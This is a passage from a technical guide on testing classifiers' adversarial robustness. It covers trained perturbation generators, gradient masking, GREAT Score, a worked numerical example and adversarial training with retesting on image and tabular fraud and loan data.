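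Finally, the tester raises the budget and trains again. Any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so the worst-case ROC-AUC can only fall or stay the same. If the measured value rises, the training has failed somewhere. For images, the tester can also compare the result with a known value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. A classifier without random layers then gives all inputs the same score, and the ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5. A generator that leaves it above 0.5 at that budget has done worse than simply turning every image grey.

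An attack that stops improving well before the classifier fails completely is also suspicious. On CodeFilling, the per-input attacks left precision between 0.78 and 0.87 even with five times the budget.

### Strong per-input attacks at the same budget

After these checks, the tester attacks the same test inputs one by one, with the same distance measure, budget and validity rules. The attack should use the true labels, many steps and several random starting points. Like the generator's training, it should keep pushing the score after the predicted label has changed. If the per-input attack lowers the ROC-AUC much further than the generator does, the generator is weak, and the tester should report the per-input result as the bound. If the two results agree, the tester can be more confident in them, though both methods may have missed stronger attacks.

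A tester with more computation available can use the ensembles of attacks that Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026. Each attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier misclassify an input, and the ensemble keeps the smallest change found. To build the ensembles, the team ran a pool of attacks on 17 classifiers and recorded how each attack improved with more computation. A program then repeatedly gave extra computation to whichever attack would bring the largest gain per unit of computation. The team checked the resulting ensembles on 13 other classifiers.

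The ensembles come in three sizes, which use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier for each input. The larger ones extend the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue if the result is close. A 50-step attack uses about 100 passes, so the smallest ensemble needs about 40 times as many.

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank classifiers. At the customary budgets, the largest ensemble did at least as much damage as AutoAttack on this many of the 13 classifiers:

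| Distance measure | Ensemble at least as strong | Average advantage in accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all the changes) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

Under an L2 budget, AutoAttack left one ImageNet classifier with 20.3% accuracy, while the largest ensemble left it with 15.5%. AutoAttack, a respected benchmark, had therefore overstated this classifier's robustness by almost five points. For L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger on average, so running both is safer than choosing one.

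These ensembles measure accuracy, not ROC-AUC. A search for the smallest damaging change stops just past the decision boundary, so it doesn't show how far the score could have moved within the budget. The tester can use an ensemble to check the generator's attack success rate and a fixed-budget attack to check its AUC drop.

Scionis and colleagues score each ensemble by how close it comes to the best result from their whole pool of attacks. A score near 100% means the rest of the pool would add little. The score doesn't measure how close the ensemble comes to the true worst case, and every attack in the pool is gradient-based.

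### When gradients mislead

An attack that follows gradients works only if they point towards damaging changes. A classifier can have useless gradients and still be fragile.

The simplest case is a classifier with extreme scores. A two-class classifier turns a raw score $z$ into a probability $p$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the slope is 0.25. At $z = 20$ it is about 0.000000002, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. An attack that follows the slope of $p$ then leaves the input unchanged. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 can produce this effect without changing any label, so it doesn't make the classifier's decisions more robust.

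Rounding causes the same problem, because a rounded value stays constant under small changes and then jumps. Random layers cause a different problem, because each run gives a different gradient, and a step that helps in one run may do nothing in the next.

In the vehicle study, the gradients were correct, but on HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling they were zero for more than 99% of the values in the altered data. This happened because the attack's loss counted only the map positions assigned to real objects, and each value affected only its own position. A gradient attack starting from the original data therefore changed only those few positions, and the model still detected the object at neighbouring positions.

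The trained generator altered whole neighbourhoods at once because its network processes nearby positions together. When Wang and colleagues kept only the part of its output where the gradient was nonzero, HEAL's precision rose from 0.201 to 0.326. The rest of the output had almost no effect on its own, so the attack needed both parts. The researchers then started the 500-step gradient attack from the generator's output instead of from the original data and random points. This lowered HEAL's precision from 0.271 to 0.209, so poor starting points had caused most of the gap between the gradient attack and the generator.

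It would be a mistake to conclude that trained generators are immune. Their training also passes gradients through the classifier, and if those gradients are zero, the generator learns nothing. A gradient attack and a generator can then both report a small drop, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- Random noise does more damage than a gradient attack.
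- One large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the classifier's internals does more damage than one with access.
- A much larger budget hardly helps.

The fix depends on the cause. For extreme scores, the tester can attack the raw scores instead of the probabilities. For random layers, they can average the gradient over many runs. For rounding, they can keep the real operation when computing the classifier's answer but treat it as if it left its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The generator for CodeFilling trained this way because that system replaces each piece of data with the nearest entry in a fixed list.

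These remedies don't always suffice. Per-input attacks adapted to CodeFilling's rounding still stopped at about the same level as the ordinary ones. The tester should therefore include at least one attack that uses no gradients, such as random search or a genetic algorithm. The Heloc results show how much this can matter, since MOEVA succeeded on 99 to 100% of records where the gradient attacks reached 38% at best. (The rules between columns may have hindered the gradient attacks there, rather than the gradients themselves.)

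### Generators trained against another classifier

A generator trained against one classifier may do little to another, so a small drop in the second classifier's performance is especially weak evidence of robustness. Awad and colleagues trained networks against RINE, a synthetic-image detector, and tested them on another detector, GramNet, using images from generators that the networks had not trained on. GramNet's recall fell to 6.20%. When networks trained against GramNet were tested on RINE, RINE's recall was 96.36%, about the same as without an attack. RINE would have looked robust from that test alone, but networks trained against RINE itself fooled it completely.

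An attack network's strength also depends on the images used to train it. Attack networks each trained on images from one of four image generators left the detector D³ with an average recall of 42.58% on images from a fifth, BigGAN. Testing a network only on the kind of images it was trained on can therefore overstate how well it would attack others.

Per-input attacks also transfer unevenly. Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied vehicles) altered 1,000 images to fool one convolutional network, then tested other classifiers on them. A ten-step gradient attack fooled the original network on 99.6% of the images but a vision transformer on only 7.5%. GRA, a gradient method designed to transfer better, fooled the same transformer on 46.3%. Switching from the first attack to GRA would have lowered the transformer's apparent accuracy from 92.5% to 53.7%.

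Adversarial training can also stop a transferred attack. Xiao and colleagues trained a generator against an ordinary digit classifier, and its attacks succeeded on 97.9% of images. Against three versions of that classifier trained on adversarial examples, they succeeded on between 5.6% and 8.0%. The generator had never trained against those versions, so these rates give only a loose bound on how robust they were.

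A generator trained against another classifier occasionally does better than the target's own. In the vehicle study, the generator trained against HEAL lowered HEAL's precision to 0.200, but one trained against UniTrans lowered it to 0.155. So HEAL's own generator had not found the best attack, even though it beat the 500-step search. If a tester has generators left over from other classifiers, trying them takes almost no extra work, and the combined worst-case scores can include their results.

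### GREAT Score and bounds from the other side

More attacks can lower the upper bound on robustness, but they cannot show that no damaging change exists. Showing that requires a lower bound, usually a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. If an attack fools a classifier with a change of length 1.3 and a proof rules out every change shorter than 0.5, the smallest damaging change has a length between 0.5 and 1.3.

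Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a quick estimate of such a lower bound, averaged over many inputs. It uses a generative model to produce realistic new examples, not attacks. The classifier labels each example, and the score for an example $x$ with correct class $c$ is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\left(p_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} p_k(x),\ 0\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. An example with probabilities of 0.90 for the right class, 0.07 and 0.03 has a lead of 0.83 and a score of 1.04. A misclassified example scores 0. GREAT Score is the average over all the examples, and Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the average L2 change needed to alter the prediction.

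If the lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, closing a lead of 0.83 takes a change of at least $0.83/L$. GREAT Score in effect sets $L$ to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, for every classifier. This number comes from a theorem about shifting the generative model's random inputs, but the proof applies it to changes in the image without showing that this is justified.

The GREAT Score cannot be a valid lower bound for every classifier. Suppose an attack can fool a classifier on every image with a change of length 0.2. Multiplying the classifier's raw scores by 1,000 doesn't change any label, so a change of 0.2 still fools it. But the multiplication moves nearly all the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and if the classifier is usually right, its GREAT Score approaches 1.25. The score is a valid lower bound only under the further assumption that the classifier's probabilities don't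 change too steeply, which the method doesn't check.

The score also assumes that the generative model matches the real data and produces images that belong to the intended class. It covers only L2 changes. The number of examples is less of a problem than the paper's own theorem suggests. With 500 examples at 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 0.8, which would make the score useless, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, lowers that to about 0.08.

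The score gives a reasonably good rough ranking of classifiers. On 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, all with some measured robustness, it ranged from 0.112 to 0.583, while an optimisation attack needed average changes of 1.084 to 1.943. Its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. Li and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.90 by adjusting how the classifiers' raw outputs are converted to probabilities, but they tuned that adjustment to the results of an attack, so the improved version still relies on attacks. The adjustment raised one classifier's score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing its labels, which again shows how much the score depends on the scale of the probabilities.

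GREAT Score's main advantages are that it is fast and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. For one large classifier it took 0.04 seconds per image, against 61 seconds for AutoAttack. Li and colleagues used it on six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on generated faces with glasses than on those without. They checked this on one service, DeepFace, with a black-box attack, which left 65.8% accuracy on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. A tester could use GREAT Score in the same way to find the groups of inputs that most need a proper attack.

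## A complete test worked through with numbers

This invented example can be checked with a calculator and a table of the normal distribution. The data have two equally common classes and 101 features. The positive class has a higher mean than the negative class on every feature, by 0.2326 on each of 100 weak features and by 1.812 on one strong feature. Within each class, the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The perturbation budget allows each feature to change by at most 0.2.

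This case adapts an example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which combined one feature that gives the right class 95% of the time with many that are barely informative. Averaging the weak features gave over 99% accuracy, but a small change to each of them cut that to below 1%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, still uses the same kind of example.

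### Two classifiers before the attack

Classifier A averages the 100 weak features. A single weak feature is barely better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.57. Averaging 100 independent features keeps the gap between the class means at 0.2326 but divides the standard deviation by √100, from 1 to 0.1. The classes are then 2.326 standard deviations apart, and the AUC formula gives Φ(2.326/√2) = 0.95.

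Classifier B uses only the strong feature. Its classes are 1.812 standard deviations apart, so its ROC-AUC is Φ(1.812/√2) = 0.90.

Each classifier's threshold is halfway between its class means, at 0.1163 for A and 0.906 for B if the negative means are 0. A classifies Φ(1.163) = 88% of cases correctly, and B classifies Φ(0.906) = 82% correctly. A is the better classifier on clean data by either measure.

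### The best perturbation

If feature $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, A's score changes by the average of the $\delta_i$. No $\delta_i$ can be below −0.2, so the score can fall by at most 0.2, and it falls that far only if every weak feature falls by 0.2. The most damaging change to a positive case is therefore −0.2 on every weak feature, and for a negative case it is +0.2. With $y = 1$ for positive cases and $y = -1$ for negative ones,

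$$\delta_i = -0.2\,y.$$

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) writes the worst change to its normally distributed data in the same form, as the product of a fixed direction, the budget and the label. The one-step gradient attack also finds this change because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the attack is exact for linear classifiers.

Each class moves 0.2 towards the other, so the gap for A becomes 0.2326 − 0.4 = −0.1674. That is −1.674 standard deviations of the average, which gives a ROC-AUC of Φ(−1.674/√2) = 0.12. The same push on the strong feature shrinks B's gap from 1.812 to 1.412, and its ROC-AUC falls to Φ(1.412/√2) = 0.84. These ROC-AUCs are exact worst cases, which a tester almost never has for a real classifier.

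In a typical positive case, the weak features average 0.2326, and the push lowers that average to 0.0326, below A's threshold of 0.1163. The strong feature falls from 1.812 to 1.612, still above B's threshold of 0.906.

### Why a generator should learn it

Suppose the tester trains one generator on positive cases and another on negative cases. For every positive case, lowering any weak feature lowers A's score, so every training example pushes the first generator's outputs in the same direction. That generator only needs to learn 100 constants that don't depend on its input, and a network can store those in the biases of its last layer. With a tanh limit, the outputs approach −0.2 without reaching it, but at −0.199 the ROC-AUC is still 0.12.

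Mopuri and colleagues found that generators can learn such fixed patterns against image classifiers too, as did Hayes and Danezis (2017) in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. In the invented case, the changes within each class are identical, so they would look suspicious in a diversity check even though no stronger attack exists.

A single generator for both classes would first have to predict each input's class. The best possible prediction from all 101 features is right 93% of the time. Using that prediction, the generator could cut A's accuracy to no lower than 27%, while the pair of generators cuts it to 20%.

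### The other measures

After the attack, the average positive case lies 0.837 standard deviations on the wrong side of A's threshold, so A's accuracy is Φ(−0.837) = 20.1%. The push never corrects a mistake, so the attack success rate is the lost accuracy divided by the original accuracy, or (87.8 − 20.1) / 87.8 = 77%. For B, the rate is (81.8 − 76.0) / 81.8 = 7%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, clean | 0.95 | 0.90 |
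| ROC-AUC, random changes of ±0.2 | 0.947 | 0.896 |
| ROC-AUC, best push | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| AUC drop | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy, clean | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy, best push | 20% | 76% |
| Flip rate | 68% | 6% |
| Attack success rate | 77% | 7% |

If the generator attacks A's own predictions instead of the true labels, it also flips nearly all of the 12% of cases that A had wrong, which corrects them, so A's accuracy is still about 32%. The ROC-AUC falls only to about 0.31, although the flip rate rises to 80%.

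### Why many small changes add up

As in the earlier example with 784 pixels, small pushes in the same direction add up. The averaging that made A accurate also makes it fragile, because it shrinks the random variation but not the push. A push of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation for a single feature, but two standard deviations for the average. B doesn't average features, so for B the push is still a fifth of a standard deviation.

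Random changes of ±0.2 typically move the average by 0.2/√100 = 0.02, a tenth as far as the attack does. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for linear classifiers in general, the advantage of a chosen direction over a random one grows with the square root of the number of features.

Size has a similar effect with real images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to several resolutions and attacked a range of networks at each one. At higher resolutions, the attack needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. They don't settle whether this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the design of the networks, so the arithmetic of classifier A may be only part of the explanation.

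### Which classifier to choose

If nobody has a reason to tamper with the inputs, A is better, by 6 percentage points of accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, says that a large loss of clean accuracy may be unreasonable where attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm. Bunzel compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses in clean accuracy of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

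When attacks are possible, the choice depends on how common they are. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the inputs, the accuracies are

$$\text{A: } 0.878 - 0.676q, \qquad \text{B: } 0.818 - 0.058q.$$

A and B perform equally well at $q = 0.097$, so B is better once the attacker alters more than about one input in ten. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, B is better once the attacker alters more than about 1% of inputs. The share of attacked inputs is probably well above both thresholds for a spam filter, but may never come close to either for a classifier that sorts readings inside a closed laboratory.

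Robustness can matter even without attackers, because ordinary faults can also move many features together. Suppose a calibration error lowers every reading by 0.2 in both classes. A's accuracy falls from 88% to 60%, but B's falls only from 82% to 81%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports a similar result on microscope images of tissue. Training on adversarial examples lowered balanced accuracy on clean images from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on images with blur, noise and similar faults. The robust classifier did better on images with such faults in four of the five datasets.

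Classifier C is a compromise that uses all 101 features and weights each by the gap between its class means. On clean inputs, C has a ROC-AUC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 93%. Under the worst attack against it, these fall to 0.37 and 41%. C beats A both with and without an attack, so the choice is between B and C. If all errors count equally, B is better than C when the attacker alters more than about 24% of inputs.

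No classifier can beat B at this budget. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows that an attacker can erase any feature whose class means lie less than twice the budget apart. Here the attacker can move each weak feature by 0.1163 towards the other class, which makes the two classes look identical on it. That leaves only the strong feature, with a gap of 1.412, so no classifier can get more than 76% right, which is B's score. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives a matching rule for the best linear classifier, in which each feature's weight is half its gap minus the budget, or zero if the budget is larger.

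The ranking depends on the budget. A and B have the same worst-case ROC-AUC, 0.89, when each feature may change by 0.029. At smaller budgets A is more robust in absolute terms, and at larger ones B is.

Which classifier is more robust also depends on the distance measure. The attack on A moves 100 features by 0.2 each, which is an L2 distance of 2. With an L2 budget of 2, an attacker could change the strong feature alone by 2, and B's ROC-AUC would fall to 0.06, below A's 0.12. A does better than B at every L2 budget. Whoever chooses between the two needs to know whether a real attacker could make one large change or only many small ones.

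### What the label describes

In this case, the label is the class an input was drawn from, so changing the input doesn't change its label. But the push does change the evidence about the class, so someone who knew both classes perfectly and saw only the changed input would also find the wrong class more likely than before.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore study a stricter kind of attack, which must leave the true odds of each class unchanged. In the invented case, those odds weight each feature by its gap. An attacker who lowers each weak feature by $t$ must make up for it by raising the strong one, by at most 0.2:

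$$100 \times 0.2326 \times t = 1.812 \times 0.2, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 0.0156.$$

A push of 0.0156 lowers A's ROC-AUC only to 0.92. B's still falls to 0.84, because tiny opposite changes to the weak features can offset a full push on the strong one. Under this rule, A is the better classifier even under attack.

The stricter rule suits labels that describe only what the input shows, and the looser one suits labels that describe where the input came from, such as "this email is spam".

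### A model report

Readers need enough detail to tell which of these rankings applies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists the lack of a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities as a flaw that can invalidate an evaluation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) is a good example of how to report the details of the attack. It states the number of restarts, the step sizes and which results are averages over several random seeds.

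The report below is for classifier A. Its data split and seeds are invented, like the rest of the case. The 95% intervals are roughly what a paired bootstrap would give if the results on 2,000 test inputs matched the formulas.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target classifier | Average of 100 features, threshold 0.1163, weights fixed throughout |
| Access | White-box while training the generators; no access to gradients at test time |
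| Budget | Each feature may change by at most 0.2 standard deviations (L-infinity, hard limit). Perturbed ROC-AUC at smaller budgets: 0.83 at 0.05 and 0.59 at 0.1 |
| Data split | 10,000 inputs to train the generators, 2,000 for validation, 2,000 for the final test (1,000 per class), used once |
| Labels | True class of the source, which the changes cannot alter; one generator per class, each trained against the true label |
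| ROC-AUC | Clean 0.950 (0.941–0.959); perturbed 0.118 (0.104–0.133); drop 0.832 (0.818–0.846) |
| Accuracy | Clean 87.8% (86.3–89.2%); perturbed 20.1% (18.4–21.9%) |
| Attack success rate | 77.1% (75.1–79.0%) of initially correct predictions |
| Controls | Random changes of ±0.2: ROC-AUC 0.947. Exact worst-case push: 0.118. Three generator seeds: all 0.12 |
| Limits | Covers independent, normally distributed features and per-feature changes only. Does not estimate how often attacks occur. If changes must preserve the true odds, the worst-case ROC-AUC is 0.92 |

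## Repairing the classifier and testing it again

After a large AUC drop, the right repair depends on the classifier's weakness. The developers may need to remove one column of a table or retrain the whole classifier. The tester should look for the cause on the validation set, because a test set that has guided the repair can no longer provide an unbiased measure of how well it worked.

### Finding the cause

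The tester can begin by averaging the generator's changes to each feature, separately for each class. If the classes are pooled, opposite changes can cancel out. In the attack on classifier A, every weak feature fell by 0.2 in positive cases and rose by 0.2 in negative ones, which averages to zero. For images, the tester can average the size of the changes over a coarse grid of regions.

A large change to a feature doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it, especially if the generator changes every value by the maximum allowed. To test whether it does, the tester restores that feature's original value in every altered input, rescores the inputs and measures how much of the lost ROC-AUC is recovered. Related features should also be restored together, because if changing either of two features is enough to fool the classifier, restoring only one will make little difference.

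A few features often account for most successful evasion. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) examines detectors with ROC-AUCs of 0.979 to 0.995. Three features accounted for more than 78% of the successful evasion in every model, and for 96% in logistic regression. The median minimum cost of evasion was also the same for linear models and two kinds of tree ensemble, so switching between them would not have helped. It is better to make those features harder to fake or to make the classifier rely on them less.

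Some of the damage may come through features that no attacker controls. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a small neural network on four financial datasets. On IEEE-CIS, a set of online payments, an attack that kept categories valid flipped the predictions on about 94 valid records. When the attack also could not change fields outside a fraudster's control, it flipped about four. On LCLD, a set of Lending Club loans, the same restriction raised the number from 2,071 to 2,832, partly because all of the attack's output was now valid. The loan classifier clearly needs repair against this attacker, though the payments classifier may not.

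Splitting the results by class shows which examples to add to the training data. If nearly all of the drop in performance comes from fraud classified as legitimate, the tester should mainly add altered fraud cases.

Finally, the tester runs the same altered inputs through models of other designs. If these models fail too, the problem probably lies in the features or the data. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found that changes made to fool one kind of model often fooled random forests and boosted trees too, and to a lesser extent neural networks for tables. A design that resists the changes is a candidate replacement, but only after an attack aimed at it has also failed.

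### Updating the classifier and generator in turn

The usual repair is adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to give the right answer on altered inputs. With a generator, the classifier's weights are no longer frozen. The two networks train against each other, and the classifier $f$ takes the place of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network:

$$\min_f \max_G \sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \ell\big(f(x_i + G(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

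The first term is the classifier's loss on the clean input and the second is its loss on the altered one. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator alters a batch of training inputs, within the budget.
2. The training program mixes the altered inputs with the clean ones, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on both.
3. The generator alters the batch again, and the updated classifier scores the result.
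4. The program adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss, and the next round begins.

A simpler method is to run the generator once over the training data, store the altered copies and train the classifier on them. But the stored changes exploit the old classifier's weaknesses. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* that an adversarial example depends on the model's parameters, so one made before training will probably differ greatly from one made afterwards. The classifier can therefore learn to handle the stored changes and still be fooled by new ones.

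Some methods fall in between. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), the generator learns a distribution of possible changes to each input, and the main model trains on random draws from it, which gives more variety than a single stored copy. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a generator against a classifier that they reset to random weights at the start of every pass through the data, so the generator can't specialise in one classifier. They then freeze the generator and use it to alter the training images of the classifier they want to protect.

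### What this training has achieved on images

In *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023) credit Wang and Yu (2019) with using a generator in place of the attack in adversarial training. The same three researchers (not the Zhao team that measured distances in latent space) extended the method in a longer study, *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian, 2023). They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against two generators at once, each allowed to change a pixel by at most 16/255.

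The generators did best when they received the sign of the classifier's gradient as input. Against a 100-step gradient attack, the repaired classifier kept 57.4% accuracy at 4/255, 45.6% at 8/255 and 23.7% at 16/255, while an ordinary classifier fell to around 0%. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points, from just above 80%.

The repaired classifiers overfitted, getting more than 90% of clean training images right but only 65 to 80% of clean test images. Increasing training from 100 to 300 passes through the data raised accuracy slightly under a one-step attack but lowered it under the 100-step attack. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the generator had settled on changes much like those of the one-step attack. A tester should therefore decide when to stop training by running a strong attack on validation data, even if the classifier is still improving against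 the generator it was trained with.

The method saves computation. Each training step needs at most five backward passes, two to obtain gradients for the generators' input and three to update the networks. Ordinary adversarial training needs one pass per attack step and one for the update, so it needs more than five once the attack has more than four steps.

Ordinary adversarial training has since produced much more robust classifiers. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255 for a modest network trained on gradient attacks. These figures are similar to the 2023 ones, but they were measured with AutoAttack, a harder test. Bunzel compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, which average 53.4% at 8/255, while the best reaches 75%.

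The frozen generator of Wang and colleagues seems to give a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy, with 48.8% accuracy under a many-step attack and 92.3% on clean images. Part of the robustness comes from two standard ways of varying training images, which reached 33.6% without the generator. The 48.8% may also be too high. A comparison classifier with ordinary adversarial training kept 68.0% accuracy under the many-step attack but only 49.0% under a one-step attack. A many-step attack should normally be the stronger of the two, so this result suggests that it was faulty.

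### Evidence from tables

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the largest comparison of repaired classifiers for tabular data. It covers more than 200 models, built from five neural network designs and tested on five datasets (botnets, loans, malware, phishing and intensive care). The attack combines a gradient method with the genetic search MOEVA, and its outputs satisfy the rules between columns. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent before and after adversarial training, with no other change to the training data.

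| Design | Loans, clean | Loans, attacked | Phishing, clean | Phishing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 |
| STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 |

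Before adversarial training, the five designs did about equally well on clean loans, but under attack STG kept 53.6% accuracy and RLN kept none. The training greatly improved RLN's accuracy under attack but severely reduced STG's. Across all 25 combinations of design and dataset, it raised accuracy under attack in 18, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five, although the paper's text says it helped in every case.

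These "accuracies" are recall, because the benchmark attacks only the class that matters, such as loans that went unpaid. The clean figures must be recall too, since a classifier that gave every loan the same answer would get either 20% or 80% of all loans right, not 0%. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so TabNet's 99.5% on phishing could be a real improvement or could mean that TabNet now flags almost everything.

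Adding synthetic records to adversarial training helped in 16 of 20 combinations. The simplest recipe, which mixes half the columns of one real record with half of another from the same class, was most often the best.

Melo and colleagues tested adversarial training on about 34 million real online card transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. They used the first ten weeks of data for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. A fraudster can change the amount, time, location or card, but can't directly change the roughly 250 features that the bank's system computes from such fields, such as the number of payments a card made in the past day. Each attack therefore changed the raw fields, and the program then recalculated some of the computed features exactly and estimated the others.

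The budget limited the total cost of the changes, on a scale where making every change as large as possible costs 100. Faking a location cost 4, changing the amount cost up to 26, and switching to a completely different stolen card cost 49. In each round, the program searched for damaging changes to 5% of the fraud cases in the training data, updated the classifier (a set of boosted decision trees), and ran a new attack on the validation set. It stopped when performance levelled off. This method searches separately for each input instead of training a generator, but it alternates between attacking and updating the classifier in the same way.

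The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 1%, because a fraud team can't investigate more alerts than that. Adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. The original classifier did no better than guessing under the most aggressive attacks. Adversarial training also reduced performance on clean data by 4 to 7%. When the attacks were small, the classifier trained at a budget of 30 beat those trained at larger budgets.

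More recent results are mixed. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, which is 20% in the LCLD dataset. Adversarial training raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on LCLD. The gains were smaller on IEEE-CIS (0.412 to 0.453) and on simulated card payments (0.501 to 0.577). A fourth dataset showed no gain, but its test set contained only about ten fraud cases.

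Djilani and colleagues repaired a tabular foundation model, which predicts from labelled examples supplied along with each query. They left its weights unchanged and gradually replaced those examples with attacked ones. On LCLD, this raised recall under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, while an adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%. That STG did much better than the one in the table above, perhaps because its training also used synthetic records.

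### Why the retest needs a new generator

The old generator learned to fool the classifier as it was before the repair. Using it against the repaired version is a transferred attack, which can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Baluja and Fischer's generator mostly failed even against an unrepaired classifier of the same design trained from different starting weights. A developer could therefore retrain a fragile classifier with a new random seed, see the old generator fail, and mistake that for a repair.

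Adversarial training makes this worse, because the classifier may learn to recognise the attack itself. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on a mix of 80% clean and 20% attacked loan records. Before this training, gradient attacks lowered the models' ROC-AUC from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87. After training on those attacks, the models scored 0.95 to 0.98 on attacked records, higher than they had ever scored on clean ones.

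An attack should not make a classifier's job easier, but these attacks may have done so by leaving a recognisable mark in the altered columns. Because the attacks were designed to make bad loans look good, a model could have learned to treat that mark as a sign of default. A real applicant would not leave such a mark. Retraining also gave only weak protection against random corruption of the same columns. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results.

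A failure against the old generator is much stronger evidence about the classifier's robustness than a pass. Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier against generators with an L2 budget of 64/255. The classifier kept 68.7% accuracy under a 1,000-step gradient attack at that budget, almost as much as on clean images, but only 22.0% against the generator from its own training. A longer gradient attack would probably not have revealed this weakness, so the retest needs a different kind of attack as well as a strong one.

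A sound retest runs as follows:

1. Freeze the repaired classifier and run the old generator on it. If the old generator still does great damage, the repair has failed.
2. Train new generators against the repaired classifier from several random seeds, with as much data and tuning as in the first test. Starting one of them from the old generator's weights is also worthwhile.
3. Add a per-input attack that played no part in the repair. After training with a generator, this could be a many-step gradient attack with random restarts. After training on gradient attacks, it should be a search that uses no gradients, such as MOEVA.
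4. Repeat the strength checks, and combine the worst scores from all the attacks.
5. If the drop is still too large, return to adversarial training with the new attacks included, and keep a fresh test set for the next retest.

### Comparing the two versions

The original and repaired classifiers should face the same inputs, budget, validity rules and kinds of attack, with each attack generated anew against each version. Otherwise, a small difference in procedure can be mistaken for a successful repair. When Zeng and colleagues ran an attack on LCLD that ignored the validity rules and then discarded the invalid records, the unrepaired network's PR-AUC was 0.306. When the attack obeyed the rules from the start, it was 0.105. A developer who used the rule-obeying attack before the repair and the other attack afterwards would have measured a gain nearly as large as that from adversarial training,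 even if the classifier had not changed.

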